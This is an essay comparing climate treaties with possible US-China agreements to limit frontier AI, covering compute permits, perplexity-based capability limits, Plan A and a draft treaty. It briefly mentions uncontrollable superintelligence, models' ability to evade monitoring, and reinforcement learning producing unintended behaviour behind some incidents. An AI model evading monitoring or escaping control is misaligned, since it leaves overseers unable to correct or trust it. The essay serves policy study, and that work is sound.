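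The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, passed all three tests. Members could not trade those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid poorer members' costs. The threat of losing trade worked so well that nobody had to carry it out. Ozone was also an easier problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential countries had reason to act even if no others did.

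### What would make an AI agreement self-enforcing?

An AI treaty could let members buy advanced chips and deny them to everyone else, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Washington can restrict where those chips go. The United States has no comparable control over China's coal supply, because China mines most of the coal it burns.

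A country could escape Montreal's trade ban by joining the treaty, but China cannot end the current American chip controls by accepting any published limit on AI. The controls therefore punish China without giving it a reason to join an agreement. Barrett also warns that harsh penalties are often less credible, and that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement may provoke a trade war. Access to foreign chips would work as an incentive only while China still needed them.

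Compliance would depend on each side's threat to resume development. In Gan's model, that threat deters cheating only while there is still time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. An agreement that relied only on detecting violations would then be unstable. If detection were almost immediate, a cheater would have perhaps only hours to complete its decisive move.

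A large enough shared danger might enforce restraint without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety methods improve at a fixed rate below that maximum. Once the best system is ahead of those methods, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety methods improve.

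Suppose that racing would raise each company's profits by 10% a year, and that safety improves at 40% of the maximum speed of development. Pacing would then raise profits by 4% a year. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once a system is ahead of safety, both companies do better by pacing together if racing carries an annual risk of disaster above

(1 − 0.4) × 10% = 6%.

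Either company might still be tempted to break away at that level. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable when the danger is high enough. Keeping new capabilities secret makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a government may value power over its rival more than a few percentage points of growth, so the danger would probably have to be greater to restrain governments than companies.

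### A growing stock of gas and a single dangerous model

Carbon dioxide does its damage by building up in the air. The Global Carbon Project expects the concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level. The world can emit about another 1,035 billion tonnes before warming reaches 2°C, according to CSIRO. China's fossil emissions for 2026 amount to about 1.2% of that. If for a year China secretly emitted twice as much as it reported, other countries would have plenty of time to respond.

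Emissions cuts add up, so if 99 of 100 equal emitters meet their targets, the world gets 99% of the planned cut. The danger from loss of control of AI depends mainly on the most capable systems. If one developer breaks an agreed ceiling and builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, the restraint of all the others may achieve nothing. An AI agreement therefore has to work almost perfectly, which makes it harder than an emissions agreement.

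It also means that states have less to settle about the past. A model that a company retired in 2023 adds little to today's danger, so negotiators would not have to decide who owes what for it. The danger from existing systems can also fall. In one scenario, Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the monthly risk at any given level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. By contrast, a year without emissions would leave most of the accumulated gas in the air.

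Some AI dangers do accumulate, like emissions. Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, and better algorithms remain known once researchers discover them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes harms that come from widespread use, such as mass unemployment and growing difficulty in telling truth from fiction. Emissions are a closer comparison for those harms.

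Negotiators on both AI and emissions are uncertain where the threshold for catastrophe lies. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) concludes that treaties can easily keep countries from crossing such a threshold if everyone knows where it is and avoiding catastrophe is clearly worth the cost. If the threshold's location is uncertain, cooperation usually collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

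Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports the same pattern in experiments. In such experiments, players contribute money to keep their group from crossing a threshold, which would cost everyone heavily. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that players still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

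Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI. Two governments could write a precise limit into a treaty, but each might still believe that it could safely go a little further. AI is a harder case than emissions because one country could reach the level where control is lost by itself.

### Measuring fuel and measuring capability

Burning a tonne of carbon completely produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide in any country and any year. Friedlingstein can therefore calculate fossil emissions from data on energy and cement production. Outsiders can also check governments' figures. Climate TRACE (2026), which makes independent estimates, has already reported that emissions fell slightly in both China and the United States in the first half of 2026.

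Inspectors can count chips, but there is no fixed ratio between compute and capability. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, counting chips is like measuring emissions by counting tonnes of coal when each tonne gives off six times as much carbon dioxide as it did the year before.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, warns against pushing the analogy with emissions too far, since "compute is not harm". He still thinks compute is a good basis for regulation because companies already meter and bill it. He proposes a cap on the compute used for high-stakes training, with permits that developers could trade. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

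Trading compute permits would create a problem that carbon markets don't have. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But if ten companies each had a permit for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sold them all to one developer, that developer could train a single model with 10<sup>26</sup>. Total compute would be unchanged, but the most capable model might be much more dangerous. A permit system would therefore also need a limit on each training run.

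### Fewer countries and much less time

China and the United States emit 45% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, but by Epoch AI's estimate they have received 82% of the world's new AI compute since 2022. A study of more than 10,000 researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025 found that three quarters worked for employers in one of the two countries, according to a TIME essay summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Perlo doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter to AI as much as they do to emissions.

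By Barrett's reasoning, this is a large advantage, because neither country could leave an agreement and expect the other to keep to it. It also leaves billions of people without a say. Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University argues that these people should help decide what AI is for and how governments control it.

AI's rapid growth works against an agreement. Negotiators took 32 months to get from the Berlin Mandate to the Kyoto Protocol. At the rate Emberson reports, world AI compute would grow about 24-fold in that time. Governments adjusted or amended the Montreal Protocol seven times in its first 11 years, but even that pace would be too slow for AI, because compute would grow more than sixfold between revisions.

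*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an anonymous blog post (act65, 2025), argues that time also helps climate negotiators, because damage becomes visible, countries meet repeatedly, and cooperation starts to look worthwhile. In a race to AGI, it argues, the first country to succeed might win for good before the others had seen any damage. The climate record only partly supports this contrast, since decades of visible warming have not kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. The incidents of July 2026 also showed that there can be public warnings about AI, although outsiders learned of the incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them.

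A government that cuts emissions pays now for benefits that arrive mostly after its leaders have left office. If the people who expect dangerous AI within a few years are right, today's leaders would face the consequences of their own decisions, which is one advantage of a short timetable.

### Is there an equivalent of solar power?

Cheap clean energy has reduced emissions without requiring governments to agree on who should make sacrifices. Clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The Montreal Protocol also relied on substitutes, and the companies that made the banned chemicals were best placed to sell the replacements.

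Solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, but narrower AI could provide only some of the benefits of general models. A system that only predicts protein structures or forecasts the weather can help scientists and farmers without being able to run a cyberattack, but it cannot replace an office worker or plan a military campaign. Such systems would be poor substitutes for general models if a company wants to automate most work or a government wants a lasting lead over its rival.

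Safety research is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney. It makes a dangerous product less harmful instead of replacing it, and it can either help or hinder efforts to slow a race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a safer race made a pause harder to accept. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, though a race can remain stable however fast safety improves.

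The first model assumes that safety research makes racing less frightening, while the second assumes that it lets companies that hold back advance faster without added danger. Safety research would therefore support an agreement best if its results determined how far both countries could go. Sharing those results would help a rival less than sharing their best AI systems, but some methods that make a system easier to control also make it more useful.

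### Why AI may be the easier case

The first reason for optimism is that few parties are involved. Gan cites earlier work which found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake, and notes that a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

The two cases also differ in who suffers. In the earlier example, the United States bore $15 of every $100 of damage from its own emissions, so it had little reason of its own to cut them. If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, the United States would suffer along with everyone else. A government that cared only about its own citizens would still have a strong reason to prevent that, even if China refused to sign anything.

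Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a state's own interest because it increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than it appears to, and makes rivals more likely to race too. The blogger act65, who otherwise sees AGI as a permanent prisoner's dilemma, accepts that the dilemma weakens if the winner is likely to lose control of what it builds.

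The argument works only if governments believe the danger is real. Climate scientists can measure warming and trace it to emissions, while AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Shared evidence could narrow the disagreement, and two governments can examine it together more easily than 200 can.

The argument also covers only systems that their makers cannot control. An AI that reliably obeyed a government and could disable a rival's defences would benefit that government and harm the rival. An agreement to limit such systems would be harder to reach than a climate agreement, because countries do not expect to defeat their rivals by emitting more carbon dioxide.

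## What limits could both countries accept?

The United States and China could probably agree on shared safety tests and rules for reporting incidents without changing their policies much, but those steps would not slow frontier development. Proposals that would slow it require more inspection, and several would either reduce the US lead or keep China in second place.

### Shared tests and incident reports

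Under the least demanding design, each government would require its developers to run an agreed set of tests before release and would tell the other government about serious incidents. Each government would check its own companies, so no foreign inspector would enter a laboratory.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They marked 430 relevant passages and graded how closely the two countries agreed on each subject.

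| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, unexplained decisions | Model tests, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability |

The two countries agree most on the mildest subjects. Both worry about dangerous capabilities, but they test for different things. American officials wanted to know how much a model adds to what a weapons maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, and tested for it. A model that refused to discuss nerve agents could pass a content test even if a user who got around the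 refusal could learn to make one. Disclosure of information is among the subjects the countries agree on least, which is a problem because incident reporting depends on it.

This evidence is also old. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from President Biden's order on AI, which Trump later revoked. But Treasury Secretary Bessent put pre-release testing on the American agenda in November 2026, so interest in the subject has continued since Biden left office.

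Both countries would give up some secrecy about their failures. They would also have to share tests carefully, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon shows which steps are difficult. They could agree on the procedure and the pass mark but keep the questions secret.

The main objection to shared tests is that a developer could pass all of them and still build a far more capable model. Supporters can reply that a later cap on capability would need an agreed way to measure it, and that shared tests would be a first step toward one.

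### Tradable compute permits

The permit market that Christoph proposed for the World Economic Forum in February 2026 would limit training itself. Regulators could check much of that training from cloud companies' billing records.

Carbon markets cut emissions cheaply because permits go to whoever values them most. That may not work between rivals. Suppose one permit would add 3 points of capability in American hands and 1 point in Chinese hands. Two ordinary companies would agree on a price somewhere between those values. But suppose each government subtracts ψ times its rival's capability from its own, as in the formula by Catalini and colleagues. If a Chinese company sold the permit, China would lose 1 + 3ψ and the United States would gain 3 + ψ. A price that suits both governments exists only if

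3 + ψ > 1 + 3ψ,

which means that ψ must be less than 1. Once each government minds its rival's gains as much as it values its own, sales across the border stop. The scheme would then amount to two national caps with a market inside each country. Whether it froze the American lead would depend on how the two governments divided the permits.

The United States would give up unlimited growth in training, and China would have to open its compute records. Christoph's discount for developers with better safeguards is the hardest part to defend. If each government decided which safeguards counted, it could be generous to its own companies, and a 50% discount for all of them would double the national cap. European governments were similarly generous when they set their own allocations in the first phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007. They issued more permits than companies needed, and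 the price fell almost to zero. A joint body could set the discounts, or the two countries could start without any.

### Limits that rise as safety improves

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* nevertheless calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or the penalty for breaking it.

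OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*,

where the *p*s are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.70 is equivalent to giving the right token a 50% chance every time.

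Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for this yardstick a week before Altman and Brockman did. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. One milestone he suggests for passing a first limit is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 raises the model's typical confidence in the right token by only about one percentage point, so a limit in that range would require very precise measurement.

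Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his three objections:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.
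- **Developers can game it.** They can change the training method so that the loss gets worse and the model does not.
- **It could make training riskier.** Companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

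Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to −70 for both. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.70, and the one that divides it into 125 scores 0.56. Scoring per character would remove that difference.

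The other objections are harder to meet. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, and so would comply with the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using. If a rival stole those algorithms, or the limit ended, capability could jump. They would therefore limit research on algorithms too, but they still support OpenAI's proposal as a start. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that perplexity has the advantage over a compute cap of reflecting gains in efficiency.

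Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Someone would have to collect these figures inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a similar job to the outside evaluators the company has promised to admit.

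OpenAI's proposal covers companies, not states. If the two governments adopted it, the inspection burden might fall mainly on the Americans. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights from before reinforcement learning, anyone can measure that model's perplexity, but outsiders would need access to American models whose weights are private. Under a common ceiling, the United States would also give up its lead in models, though not its lead in chips.

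### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Larsen and Lifland belong to, published a much larger scheme in July 2026. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blog Planned Obsolescence calls it an arms control deal in which the two countries would jointly regulate frontier development so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners.

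Under Plan A, companies in several countries would keep building larger models, but slowly and under verification, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An unsigned summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives more detail. Auditors would track 98.5% of AI chips at approved sites. AI capability would grow quickly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade, once models matched human geniuses, while researchers worked on controlling them. The verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes that hidden computing won't become feasible for about ten years.

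The United States would give up its chance of a decisive victory, and China would give up much of the secrecy around its chips. Semafor reports that some advocates of faster development reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that people must avoid the risks to benefit from the growth.

A more practical objection is that auditors would miss some chips. If they missed 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, that would be about 300,000 chips. If those were all as powerful as H100s and one developer could use them together, it could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six days. Legal projects would have about 65 times as much compute, so a hidden project would struggle to overtake them while they kept advancing. But that protection would weaken during the planned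 pause, when legal projects would stop advancing.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would stop AI development much earlier. Besides the cap on new training runs, it would limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and deny chips to countries that did not join.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Its decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto proposals from the technical body that ran the system day to day. The head of that body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If the consensus rule also covered surprise inspections, either country could block a search of its own sites. Scher and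 colleagues therefore expect each country to keep gathering its own intelligence.

Inspectors from both countries would have to be present for any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and approve it in writing. The developer would show them all its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

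Even with a threshold as low as 16 chips, a small unmonitored group of chips could be used to break the limit on further training of an existing model. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden data centres, 16 chips would need about three years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but less than four months to reach 10<sup>23</sup>. This loophole matters because anyone can download the Chinese models.

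Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows international inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

The agreement might at first preserve much of the United States' lead, although Scher and colleagues expect the country to lose it. Existing models would stay in use, Chinese developers could not train larger ones to catch up, and most of the chips would still be American. China would therefore have to accept second place as well as foreign inspectors, terms that even a government that fears superintelligence would find hard to accept.

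Scientists in both countries would probably object most to the limits on research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but argue that without them, better algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI possible on consumer computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could look for violations by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. Neither method would work well if a government ran a forbidden project in secret.

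The draft could also help governments watch and control their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

### How a limit would end

A government may be more willing to join a treaty it can leave, but less willing if its rival can leave easily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines how a compute cap might handle this. Most of the earlier agreements it reviews, on nuclear weapons, warships and the environment, specify how a member may withdraw, but none specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

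The paper grades possible conditions for relaxing a cap on AI. "Accuracy" means how well the condition tracks the real danger.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

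A fixed end date for the cap is easy to check, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race again. A record without incidents is weak evidence that more capable models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but experts disagree about how to measure it.

The paper therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took four months, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Five years is much longer than the 19 months that cooperation lasts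 in Gan's main example, so the two countries would probably have to limit their stocks of chips as well.

The rule for settling disagreements matters as much as the notice period. Under the five-year plan, either country could end the limit by refusing to extend it, which would strengthen the government keener to race. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council could raise the thresholds only if both countries agreed, so the more cautious government would have the stronger position. A state unsure how dangerous AI is would probably find the five-year plan easier to join, but the plan would also protect it less.

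The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that holding a country to a lower limit than its rival can lead it to withdraw. Japan agreed to limit its large warships to three fifths of the American total. It later demanded equality, failed to get it, and in 1934 gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. China might likewise accept a lower compute limit for a few years but demand equal terms at the first renewal.

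### Comparing the designs

| Design | Would it freeze the present lead? | Does it need intrusive inspection? | Would it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests and incident reports | No | No | Partly, because companies might keep tests they already use |
| Compute permits | Yes, if permits follow present use | Some: chip counts and billing records | Perhaps, because permit owners would want to keep it |
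| Rising limits on capability | No, if both countries have the same ceiling | Yes, for private models | Doubtful without a law or treaty |
| Plan A | Depends on how the two share growth | Yes, at data centres | It would have to last for more than a decade |
| Draft treaty | Largely, at first | Yes: code, data and staff | Better than a declaration, but a president could still withdraw |

The easiest design for both countries to accept would do the least to slow development. Permits are a possible compromise, though they would not cover gains from better algorithms. A common capability ceiling would treat the two countries more equally, but AI companies would have to let evaluators in.

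A change of government could undo an agreement of any design. Plan A would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. Even Senate consent gives limited protection, since President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without another Senate vote. An agreement would be more durable if leaving it had immediate drawbacks, such as losing access to chips or freeing a rival to stop holding back.

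### Is any conditional pause politically possible?

A conditional pause is an offer to stop if the other country stops too. Sceptics can argue that neither country is offering this, however well researchers design the terms. Trump rejected a slowdown without asking whether China would join one. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Even the companies that want limits intend to keep building more capable models.

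Another difficulty is that a government could promise to stop if its rival did, then say for years that the rival's compliance was unproven. While verification remains immature, that excuse would be hard to refute, and the government would give up nothing by making the promise. A president who made a sincere offer would face political attacks at home before China had replied.

Supporters answer that political limits can change quickly, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI company employees who signed the letter on pacing wanted Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Neither government would have to promise a pause now, and having the tools ready would shorten the delay if both later wanted one. The sceptics may still be right that a major accident would lead each government to blame the other and race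 harder.

Companies can slow down a little without any agreement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But if every leading American company paused for six weeks at a time while Chinese developers kept closing the gap at a steady pace, about four to six pauses would use up the American lead of six to nine months.
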